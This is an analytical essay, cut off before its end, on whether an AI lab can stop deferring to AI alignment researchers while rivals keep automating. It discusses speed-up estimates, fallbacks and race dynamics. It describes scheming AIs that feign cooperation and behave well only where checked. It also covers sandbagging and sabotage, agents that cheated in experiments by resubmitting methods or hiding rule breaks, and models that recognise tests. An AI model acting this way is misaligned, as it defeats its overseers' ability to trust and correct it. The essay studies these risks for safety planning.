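# Can a Laboratory Stop Trusting Its AI Alignment Researchers if Rivals Keep Automating?

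## What does it mean to defer to AI alignment researchers, and to stop?

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and of checking that they do. Much of it is experimental, such as training a model in a new way and measuring whether its behaviour improves, or looking inside a model for signs of deception. Other parts are closer to philosophy, such as the question of what it would mean for a system cleverer than any person to act faithfully on a person's behalf. Until recently people did nearly all of this work, but the companies that build the most capable models have begun to use them for research. *When AI builds itself* describes how Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, including some safety research.

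The main motive for deferring is speed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, explains why with two feedback loops. In one, capable AI systems help build more capable ones. In the other, AI systems that people can use safely help make the next systems safe. If the first loop accelerates while the second still depends on human researchers, who are few and slow, the safety work will probably come too late. This could be avoided if the problem turns out to need only a little work or if developers deliberately hold capabilities back, but Carlsmith doubts that they will hold back for very long.

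Carlsmith proposes aiming first for an AI system that can safely do all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that building such a researcher is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability that does what people intend. So if people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the researcher. If they couldn't, the researcher might still help them do it. He grants that both the direct route and the route through an AI researcher could fail, which would leave people to either refrain from building superintelligence or find some way to enhance human researchers.

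### What people can check

How much trust this plan requires depends on what people can check. If an AI system claims to have made some training code run faster, anyone can run the code and time it. An ordinary scientific result takes more effort to check, but scientists have decent ways to do it, such as repeating the experiment, looking for other explanations and testing the next prediction. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating alignment research of this kind. He is more worried about what he calls conceptual research, where no experiment or proof settles the matter and people have to judge by thinking about it. His examples are philosophy and futurism, and people have a poor record of reaching agreement in either.

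An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 shows the checkable kind at its best. The company gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The scale had a floor, the weak supervisor's own performance, and a ceiling, the performance of the strong model after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it, over 800 cumulative hours and for roughly $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, so people could see how well the agents had done. (They could also see a weakness: the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.)

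Now suppose there is no rubric, and the agents report that a training method will keep working in a model more capable than any that exists. Nobody can test that claim in advance. A laboratory that builds its next model because of that report is deferring to the agents. Deference means acting on an AI system's research or judgment without being able to check it adequately. Supervised use means using AI labour only where people, or tools they trust, check the result.

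That definition depends heavily on what "adequately" means. People can use AI to help them check AI, an approach researchers call scalable oversight, but it is unclear how far this help extends. Carlsmith finds it hard to imagine such techniques enabling an average online crowd worker to evaluate new work in string theory. People can also study the AI researcher instead of its research, by watching how it behaves on tasks they can check and inferring how it behaves on tasks they can't. This inference is reasonable if the system is honest, but much weaker if it is scheming, meaning that it feigns cooperation while working towards power for its own ends. A scheming system has a strong incentive to behave well on the tasks people can check.

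### Degrees of deference

A laboratory can defer to AIs partly or fully. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI risk, describes a spectrum in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*. At one end is control, where developers treat the AI as a worst-case schemer and set up safeguards so that it couldn't do great harm even if it tried. At the other end is full deference, where developers no longer have control and use and trust the AI for everything. They would be in trouble if it turned out to be seeking power for itself. For Greenblatt, "everything" extends well beyond alignment research and includes building the AI's successors, handling outside threats and making strategic decisions.

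Both conditions can hold to a greater or lesser extent, so deference can be partial. A laboratory might keep weak safeguards that catch some kinds of misbehaviour, and defer only in a few areas that are hard to check while people do the work in the others. It can also trust the AI completely on some tasks and keep it under control on the rest. Greenblatt expects this second arrangement to matter well before anyone defers fully, which seems right, because a laboratory can drift into it one task at a time.

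A laboratory can use very good AI researchers without fully deferring to them. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" only for the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe or good. Short of that point, automated research could run at its own pace while people read the output and step in only when they find a problem. This arrangement is attractive because it slows the research very little when things go well, but it depends on people recognising a problem when they see one.

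The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo divides the subject another way, into trust-handoffs and decision-handoffs. In a trust-handoff, people rely on AIs not to betray them, although the AIs could. In a decision-handoff, the AIs make the decisions, even if a person still formally approves them. Either kind can be small. A programmer whose AI assistant could have added a security hole without his noticing has handed over some trust. If he accepts whatever design the assistant suggests, he has also handed over decisions. Large handoffs involve whole companies or countries, such as when an AI system designs and aligns its own successor, or negotiates a treaty while the committee overseeing it has stopped objecting.

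Someone can trust an AI without handing decisions over to it. Kokotajlo compares this to a nonprofit board choosing a chief executive. The board may be certain that a candidate would never lie to it and would leave if dismissed, but still not want him in charge because his values or appetite for risk differ from its own. Kokotajlo guesses that powerful actors will trust AIs too early and hand decisions over to them too late.

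The distinction between handing over decisions and handing over trust is useful for thinking about how to stop, even though neither handoff has a clear date. A firm's employees could wreck it tomorrow if they all agreed to, yet few people would say the shareholders handed over their trust on a particular day. Suppose a worried laboratory requires a person to approve every change to its training process. If that person cannot follow the changes, the laboratory has taken back the decisions only on paper, and it still has to trust the AI, which could betray it as easily as before.

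### Ways of taking the work back

Withdrawal means ending or narrowing deference after a laboratory has given it. The laboratory may keep using the same AI under supervision. Its fallback is the way of working it returns to. There are several possible fallbacks, and they differ greatly in what the laboratory must give up.

Narrowing the scope of deference slows a laboratory least. The AI goes on running experiments whose results people can measure, while people take back, for example, the judgment of whether a new model is safe to train further. Work slows only in that area. This is sensible if the AI is honest but has poor judgment about conceptual questions. It is a poor response to evidence of scheming because, as Carlsmith points out, schemers might obstruct the work in some domains and leave others alone, so good conduct in the areas the AI keeps offers little reassurance.

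A laboratory can instead keep the model and return to supervised use for all its work. It then gives up every result that nobody can check, and gets the rest only as fast as people and tools can check it. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. A scheming model may also hold back good research it could do, which researchers call sandbagging. The laboratory could then check everything it receives, find no sabotage, and still be getting second-rate work.

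A laboratory may want to return to an older model if the latest training run seems to have caused the problem. Its research would still run at software speed, but it would lose the most recent gains in ability, which can be large. On the most open-ended coding tasks at Anthropic, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, so returning to the model from six months earlier would have reduced it to about one in four. These figures are rough because another Claude model did the scoring and the mix of tasks changes over time. The laboratory also needs good reason to trust the older model, and the newer model's code and findings stay in use until somebody reviews them.

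Last, people can do the research alone. This removes the risk of new sabotage by AI researchers but gives up all of their labour. It may also be hard, because people may be out of practice. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and one employee said they had not written any code for about five months. Reviewing solutions does not exercise the ability to produce them, and a reviewer can still sound competent long after that ability has faded. A laboratory that wants people as its fallback therefore has to keep them in practice, at some expense, even while that practice looks like a waste of time.

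All these options assume that the AI lets people take the work back. In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt wants any AI that people defer to to be corrigible, meaning that it keeps accepting correction from some group of people or from an institution that people ultimately run. He does not see much hope of recovery if the AI is scheming and the laboratory has already given up control, though recovery would be likelier with weaker AIs. Withdrawing deference is therefore mostly a remedy for AIs that turn out to be mistaken or unreliable, and for scheming AIs that people come to suspect while safeguards still hold.

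### Where practice stood in late 2026

Nobody has yet deferred fully to AI in Greenblatt's sense. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives the most detailed public figures on how far one company has gone, including a prototype R&D Automation Index. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic rates its research and development tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

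By this measure, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None of the measured work was at AL5, which, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, would require a system to find a problem, decide what to do about it, then develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement.

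The rise is striking, but the index is a shaky instrument. Anthropic compiled it from its own internal records, including messages on Slack. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company itself acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. The index also covers AI development as a whole. In a sample week in July, safety work took only about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development, so the 26% could be badly off as a figure for alignment research. (Computing power is itself an imperfect guide, since some safety research needs more thought than hardware.)

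A deeper limit is that "a person supervises" can mean anything from close reading to a glance. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking oversight alongside automation, because existing data may not show whether people's ability to oversee AI research keeps up as the research accelerates. Anthropic has published some figures on oversight. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor screened all of their actions before execution and blocked roughly one decision in 47,000. A second system checked activity afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those went on to a person.

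By the definitions above, this is supervised use to the extent that the monitors are trustworthy. But Mint describes the monitoring as a defence against threats and against bad behaviour that builds up gradually across agents, so an action can pass it and still rest on a mistaken research conclusion. The published figures are not enough to determine how much small-scale, task-by-task deference already happens, though it would be surprising if there were none.

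An outside assessment also puts Anthropic well short of full deference. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, found in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that development was running at about twice the pace of a year earlier. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, METR also concluded that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Outsiders have limited means of checking this conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

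So there is still time to decide how a laboratory would take the work back. But Greenblatt, who would much rather buy time than defer in a hurry, expects avoiding deference to become less and less competitive as AI systems improve. A laboratory that has already deferred and wants to stop faces the same pressure. Even if its policies give it the right to stop using AI researchers it no longer trusts, and it has maintained a fallback, its managers may never use that right if doing so would let rivals with their own AI researchers pull ahead.

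## How much slower does research go without them?

How far rivals would pull ahead depends first on how much a laboratory's AI researchers speed up its research. The speed ratio, s, is the pace of research with deference divided by the pace after withdrawal. If a laboratory does twice as much research while it defers as it would after stopping, s is 2. A laboratory could measure s cleanly by taking AI away from half of its teams and comparing the two halves a year later, but none seems to have tried this. The nearest substitute is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which compares the company with its own past.

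### What METR measured

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark results, computing power, headcount and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the company made about two years of progress at its old pace in one year.

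That interval understates METR's uncertainty. It covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the relative difficulty of the benchmark tasks, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Press accounts quote different ranges, but 1.3 to 3 is the best one to use because it also reflects the interviews and the evidence that Anthropic kept out of the published version.

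The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR thinks the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. But Brinsa reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in Anthropic's private risk report. In the public version, Anthropic had said that AI was not yet doubling the speed of research.

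Even the evidence that Anthropic redacted might not settle the question, because METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish gave competition as the reason for the redactions, saying that explaining what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. So competition also keeps outsiders from finding out how much research would slow without the AI researchers.

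The 1.9 figure compares Anthropic this year with Anthropic in earlier years, and other things changed in between, so even if it is exactly right, it doesn't equal s. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Taken literally, this means that AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, the company would be running at 1.18 times its old pace, and dividing 1.9 by 1.18 gives an s of about 1.6.

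The 1.6 figure is probably too low for a laboratory that gives up AI completely. The pace of Anthropic's staff before October 2025 already reflected some help from AI, and people who have stopped writing code might now be slower than they used to be. If a laboratory instead returns to supervised use, the figure is probably too high. Anthropic's researchers told METR that most of the speed-up comes from AI assisting people, with little fully autonomous work so far, so a laboratory could keep much of that assistance and check the results. Its research in late 2026 might then slow only slightly, though the amount depends on how carefully people were checking before.

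### Why staff report a factor of twelve

Anthropic's employees give a much higher number. In informal Slack polls, they estimated that the latest internal model let them work up to 12 times faster in October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). That was double the gain they reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If s were really 12, withdrawing the AI researchers would be almost the same as shutting down.

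METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Staff put little effort into their answers (they voted with emoji), and a gain in one person's productivity does not speed up a whole company by the same factor. Suppose a project takes 100 days without AI, and AI makes 50 of those days 12 times faster. Researchers spend the other 50 waiting for training runs, deciding what to try and talking to colleagues, which AI doesn't speed up. The project now takes about 54 days, a speedup of 1.8 times. The part that doesn't get faster limits the speedup of the whole, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. So the employees could be right about their own work even if the company sped up much less.

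People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the 19% figure is out of date, but people may still misjudge how much they help. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants reported that AI made them three times as fast at the median, but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

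Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a stricter reading of an earlier figure of fourfold productivity. On this reading, Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all its AI assistance if its technical staff could instead do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The essay calls it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were worth that much.

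The more objective measures are not conclusive either. Anthropic reported that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, argues that coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's effective output, provided that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. His estimate depends heavily on that assumption, and some of his colleagues disagree with him. It also measures each researcher's output, which, again, can rise by more than the company's pace.

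### From a slower pace to a lag

Suppose that a laboratory and its rival start level and work at the same pace. The laboratory then withdraws, and its pace falls by a factor of s. After T months the rival has made T months of progress. The laboratory has made as much as it used to make in T/s months. It is therefore behind by

T − T/s = T(1 − 1/s)

months, counted at the rival's pace. With s = 1.9, a withdrawal of six months leaves the laboratory 2.8 months behind. With s = 5 it ends up 4.8 months behind.

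| Speed ratio (s) | Months behind after a six-month withdrawal | Months needed to close that gap at the slower pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 12 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 24 |

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 therefore gives a lag of between about six weeks and four months. The lag can never exceed the length of the withdrawal, because even a laboratory that stopped work entirely for six months would be only six months behind. This limit makes a high speed ratio look less alarming than it is, because the rival makes a great deal of progress each month when s is large. The last column shows how much longer the laboratory would take, without returning to deference, to reach the point where the rival stood when the six months ended. That time is T(s − 1), which has no upper limit.

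The formula assumes the rival keeps a steady pace. If the rival's AI researchers are improving, its pace will rise during the six months and the lag will be longer. The lag will be shorter if the laboratory can copy some of the rival's discoveries. A laboratory that starts with a lead would use it up before falling behind.

The speed ratio should grow as AI speeds up more of the work. In the 100-day project above, AI sped up half of the work. If it later speeds up 90 of the 100 days by the same factor of 12, the project takes 17.5 days and the ratio rises from 1.8 to 5.7, even though the AI is no faster at any single task. Most of the gain comes from AI taking over work that only people could do before, and people have to do that work again when the laboratory withdraws the AI. The share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude leads is already rising quickly, and staff told METR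 of early signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

A bottleneck that AI cannot remove would limit the ratio. If every experiment has to wait for scarce computing power, AI researchers will have to wait just as people do. Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. But METR has little confidence in this conclusion, and its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during its work.

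A laboratory that bases its fallback plan on today's ratio is therefore probably planning for a much smaller loss than it will face. Withdrawing trust slows research least now, while the laboratory defers little to AI, and will slow it more as the laboratory comes to depend on AI for more of the work.

### What milder limits would do

Rather than give up AI researchers altogether, a laboratory could keep its newest model out of AI research for a while and rely on the previous one, much as it might fall back on an older model it trusted more. A rule that requires this after every advance is called a waiting period. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed one of 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled its effects, and *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the results.

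The model tracks two milestones. The first is an AI that can fully automate AI research at the level of the best people, and the second, which comes later, is one that can automate nearly all white-collar work. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days delays the first by a median of about 2 months and the second by about 3.5 to 5 months. The delay probably grows because each AI starts helping with research later, so the next one arrives later and then goes through its own waiting period. A 14-day period, which Anthropic has said it will try, would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if it applied throughout.

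These are medians of very wide distributions, and the assumptions are generous. Lifland assumes that the longer period began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement to a model. A laboratory under pressure would be tempted to declare most improvements too small to count.

In Lifland's third and most surprising estimate, delaying one run of pretraining (the first and largest stage in building a model) by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That is about a twentieth of the time the laboratory appears to have given up. Lifland suspects this estimate is a little too low, but even doubling it would give less than a week.

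The delay is so small because research and development continue. During those six weeks, the laboratory's people and AI systems can keep improving algorithms, preparing data and working on the later stages of training, using existing models. When the run starts, it can use what they have learned. A laboratory could therefore postpone a training run to look cautious without slowing its research much. Withdrawal is different because it takes labour out of the research itself.

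### Alignment research itself

The evidence so far concerns how quickly models become more capable. No one has published a comparable figure for alignment research. METR's assessment was going to include a check of how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The remaining evidence comes from a handful of experiments on how well AI agents do particular kinds of research.

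The most favourable evidence comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten failings, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. Five agents worked in parallel on each failing for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one on a small model for about half an hour and saw how it scored on several benchmarks. For all ten failings, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a further benchmark that the researchers had hidden from the agents. The methods selected for further testing also held up on models up to 4.7 times larger.

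Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the ten failings, allowing them up to eight hours each. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not help. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a person.

Chen and colleagues rightly decline to treat the result as a direct comparison between people and agents, so these numbers don't show that agents do alignment research many times faster. The people had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so benefits from luck. On three of the seven failings, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact, which made the best human idea easy to beat. The experiment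 does show that agents can search through far more methods than people can, and a laboratory that gave up this capacity could not replace it by hiring.

A laboratory could in principle continue this kind of research after withdrawing deference, because the use is largely supervised: benchmarks that people chose in advance decide whether a method works. The difficulty is checking for cheating, which Chen and colleagues found in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, and others concealed that they had broken a rule. The monitor that read each method's code before approving it ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents. A laboratory that had stopped trusting that model could hardly trust it as the monitor, and would need another model or a lot of human reading.

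Agents do much worse when there is no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent with six days and $3,000 of model use. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original papers' authors reviewed the agents' papers and clearly rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

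The agents' main weakness was judgment. Their initial ideas resembled those of the human authors, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning it. They also stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Repeating one case with a different company's model produced much the same outcome.

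The test used only two papers, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work and had already answered the same question in their own way. One paper was about personas and the other about TabPFN, a model for tables of data, so they bear on conceptual alignment research only by analogy. Newer models are now available, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with them. Still, the agents lacked the abilities that conceptual alignment research needs most, such as telling whether a question has really been answered.

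Together, the two experiments suggest that alignment research would not have slowed much in mid-2026 if a laboratory had stopped deferring to AI agents. The agents were strong at work people could check, which a laboratory could have continued under supervision, but they did not yet have much to offer on other work. This will change if agents acquire better judgment, because a laboratory would then lose the most on work it cannot check.

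Pace is also hard to measure in those areas. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even without sabotage, automated alignment research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving a laboratory confident in a wrong conclusion. Such a programme would look fast, but if only sound results count, the true speed ratio for alignment research is lower than the apparent one and could conceivably be below 1.

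### Why capabilities work has to slow down too

A laboratory that distrusts its AI alignment researchers could take them off alignment research but leave the same models working on capabilities, so that it keeps up with its rivals. This is close to the worst option for safety. The lag formula also applies within a laboratory, with its capabilities teams in place of the rival. If s is 1.9 for alignment research, then after six months that research is 2.8 months further behind the models it is supposed to make safe. The laboratory would also be letting a system it suspects of sabotage help build that system's successors.

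Alignment research may fall far behind capabilities research even before a laboratory withdraws its AI alignment researchers. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, argues that automation favours capabilities research. Capabilities can be scored, for example by whether code runs or a proof is correct, and a model cannot fake a high score on a task it is unable to do. An automated researcher can therefore work to improve the score repeatedly, and developers can train models on it. Properties like honesty or willingness to accept correction are hard to define, let alone score, and a model can fake them if it recognises that it is being tested. Lermen cites Anthropic's study of Claude Mythos, in which tools that examine a model's internal workings found signs of such recognition in 29% of test transcripts, although the model mentioned it in only about 1%. Alignment research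 also has to answer conceptual questions that capabilities research can ignore, such as what a system should do when the people instructing it disagree.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues is the best reply to this. They point out that public benchmarks already exist for many alignment failures, and their agents made steady progress on ten of these failures. The improvements mostly carried over to longer, open-ended audits that nobody had used to select the methods. In an early trial on a much more powerful model, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then came close to the released model's scores on the same ten failures. Lermen concedes that some areas of alignment have benchmarks. Some capabilities research isn't measurable either, since the agents that failed in the study by Kirgis and colleagues were doing ordinary AI research.

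This reduces the asymmetry but doesn't remove it. Chen and colleagues chose failings that are easy to measure, which they contrast with problems such as scalable oversight, where people struggle to judge the results. Their tests also cannot rule out that a more capable model would learn to pass the audits and behave differently elsewhere. Capabilities researchers can make a lot of progress by improving only what they can measure, but alignment researchers must also address failings they don't know how to measure, because the most dangerous ones may be those that a model hides.

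If Lermen is even partly right, it matters a great deal which research the laboratory takes AI off. Suppose, for illustration, that AI makes capabilities research five times faster and alignment research twice as fast. With AI on both, six months yield 30 months' worth of unaided work on capabilities and 12 on alignment. If the laboratory takes AI off alignment alone, it gets 30 and 6. If it takes AI off both, it gets 6 and 6. Only the last option keeps alignment research moving at the same pace as capabilities research, and it leaves the laboratory 4.8 months behind in capabilities compared with a rival that keeps using AI on both.

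## Is falling behind worse than carrying on with AI researchers one distrusts?

Falling several months behind would obviously worry a laboratory that cared only about profit, but it should also worry one that cares mainly about safety. If the laboratory stops relying on the AI researchers it distrusts, and a rival then loses control of a superintelligence, the laboratory's staff will die along with everyone else. So it has to decide which is more dangerous, carrying on with AI researchers that may be working against it or letting a rival build superintelligence first.

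### Reasons to fear second place

Falling behind may be worse if the rival is less careful. In an essay on capability restraint (deliberately slowing the development of more capable AI for safety), Carlsmith names two motives for continuing to race whatever others do: believing that your own AI will be safer than your competitor's, and wanting to be the winner if no catastrophe happens. That belief about safety is easy to hold, but competing laboratories can't all be right about it. A laboratory considering withdrawal would also struggle to defend it, having just found reasons to doubt its own AI.

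The rival may also be an authoritarian state or a company controlled by one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives this as one of his reasons for rejecting a pause. Anthropic argued in another 2026 publication that democracies must lead because whoever leads can shape the rules and norms that govern AI. Carlsmith is more torn. He worries that if democracies restrain themselves, an authoritarian country could gain permanent military and economic dominance, and he thinks people in AI safety have been too unwilling to admit this trade-off. Some of them may doubt that permanent authoritarianism is remotely as bad as extinction, or that anyone will be able to control a superintelligence, but he doesn't think either doubt is strong enough to set the worry aside.

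The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that "authoritarian" describes how a state treats its own people, and doesn't show that the state threatens anyone else. This is a fair point about present intentions, but Carlsmith worries about what a government could do once nobody could resist it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replies to Amodei that America's lead over China is large, and that there are other ways to manage the risk of China catching up. The argument also applies less if a laboratory's nearest rivals are in its own country, because its withdrawal then puts another domestic company in front, and the country may keep its lead.

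A third fear is that a company that falls behind will lose influence over how the industry behaves. Amodei's strategy for Anthropic, which he calls a "Race to the Top", is to adopt good safety practices and use market pressure to spread them. When a recruit joins because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works better for the leading company, but he concedes in a footnote that it works to some extent for others. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz goes further, arguing that if a company can spread good practices from second place, it doesn't need to compete for the lead as well, and that doing so encourages everyone else to go faster.

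This is a good reply if the delay is short. Recruits and customers care about more than who is first, so a laboratory that fell three months behind would probably keep most of its influence. But one that fell two years behind might attract few recruits.

Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research raises a different difficulty, which is that some dangers come from outside the laboratory, and it can't control when they arise. Another project's AI might be misaligned, terrorists might use AI to make biological weapons, or a hostile state might use it to gain a military advantage. The AIs that people defer to must be capable enough to handle each danger when it arises, and Greenblatt thinks that staying ahead of rivals is "probably roughly necessary" for this. He even allows that a developer might sometimes reduce the overall risk by building an AI so capable that the developer can't be confident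 it is aligned, for instance if that AI could slow other projects down.

He guesses that, with about a month of lead time, the AIs people defer to would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks, provided people make a good start with them. Withdrawing AI researchers for six months would set a laboratory back 2.8 months at METR's estimate of the speed-up, so it could use up that lead.

But Greenblatt mostly assumes that the AIs aren't scheming, and a laboratory considering withdrawal may not be able to assume that. It might want to stay ahead so that its AI can design defences against engineered viruses, for example, but it can't rely on those defences if it suspects the AI of sabotage. His argument is therefore much stronger when a laboratory distrusts its AI researchers' competence or judgment than when it distrusts their motives.

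### What a laboratory can do from behind

A laboratory that drops out of the race can still do safety research and give the results away. Carlsmith points out that it could probably devote more of its resources to this, because it would no longer need them to keep up. Greenblatt also regards publishing and promoting alignment methods as a way to reduce the danger from other developers' AIs, since rivals could use those methods to make their AIs safer.

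The laboratory can also publish bad news. If it finds that its AI researchers have been sabotaging experiments, rivals that trained theirs in much the same way have a reason to look for sabotage too. Such a warning could matter more than any new method, and a laboratory doesn't need to be in the lead to give it.

All of this depends on rivals using what they receive. A method that works on the models of a laboratory six months behind may fail on the leader's, and the leader may decline to use it if it slows training. Carlsmith accepts that the developers who stay in the race will still pose the risk the laboratory wanted to avoid. According to a summary from Fudan University, Anthropic similarly thinks that one laboratory pausing alone would achieve much less than several pausing together.

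Still, coming first is only worthwhile if the laboratory controls what it has built. If it wins with a scheming AI, the AI controls the outcome. That would be a decisive argument for withdrawal if the laboratory knew its AI was scheming, but usually it will only suspect this.

Kokotajlo's essay *Types of Handoff to AIs* says that, to a first approximation, people should hand over trust only to trustworthy AIs. Greenblatt disagreed in the discussion below the essay. He thought it could very plausibly be right to give up control while there was still a serious chance that the AIs were scheming, because the alternatives might be worse. Kokotajlo urged him not to make this seem normal, but he had already allowed in the essay that every other option might be worse, and he doubted that they disagreed much in substance. They left open how large a "serious chance" could be before carrying on became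 the worse choice.

### A stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios does in the headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by rushing, whatever the other side does, so both rush and end up worse off than if both had held back. If the AI race is like this, a laboratory can never benefit from withdrawing unless something outside the game, such as an enforceable agreement, changes the payoffs.

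Carlsmith gives an example in which the race is less hopeless. Your country and a rival could each build superintelligence. If only your country builds it, the chance of extinction is 50%, and otherwise you shape the world that follows. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival shapes that world. If neither rushes, the eventual chance of extinction is 10%, and otherwise the outcome is somewhere between what the two countries want.

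If the other country rushes, you do better to rush too, because that reduces the risk of extinction by ten percentage points and gets you a better world if everyone survives. But if the other country holds back, rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%. You might well prefer to hold back too, even without a treaty and even if you care nothing for the other side, because you don't want to die.

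Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag if they cooperate, but either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other does, but will settle for a hare if he expects the other to do the same. Both hunting the stag and both hunting hares are stable outcomes, and which one happens depends on what each hunter expects. Carlsmith concludes that assuming the worst about a rival can be self-fulfilling.

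He does not claim that the real race is a stag hunt. One side may not believe that AI could cause extinction, in which case it will rush whatever others do and see no point in a joint slowdown. By late 2026 some people at the leading American companies had said publicly that they saw the danger. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as believing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. His colleague Leo Gao went further, writing that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down". These statements make a stag hunt more plausible between American companies, but they are little evidence of whether a Chinese company or government would see the game the same way.

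### How much risk justifies withdrawal

Carlsmith doesn't put values on the outcomes, but we need some to work out when withdrawal is the better choice. As an illustration, we can value a laboratory's own good outcome at 1, its rival's good outcome at 0.5, a shared one at 0.75 and extinction at 0. We also treat withdrawal as holding back and assume for now that a laboratory that withdraws while its rival rushes is certain to lose.

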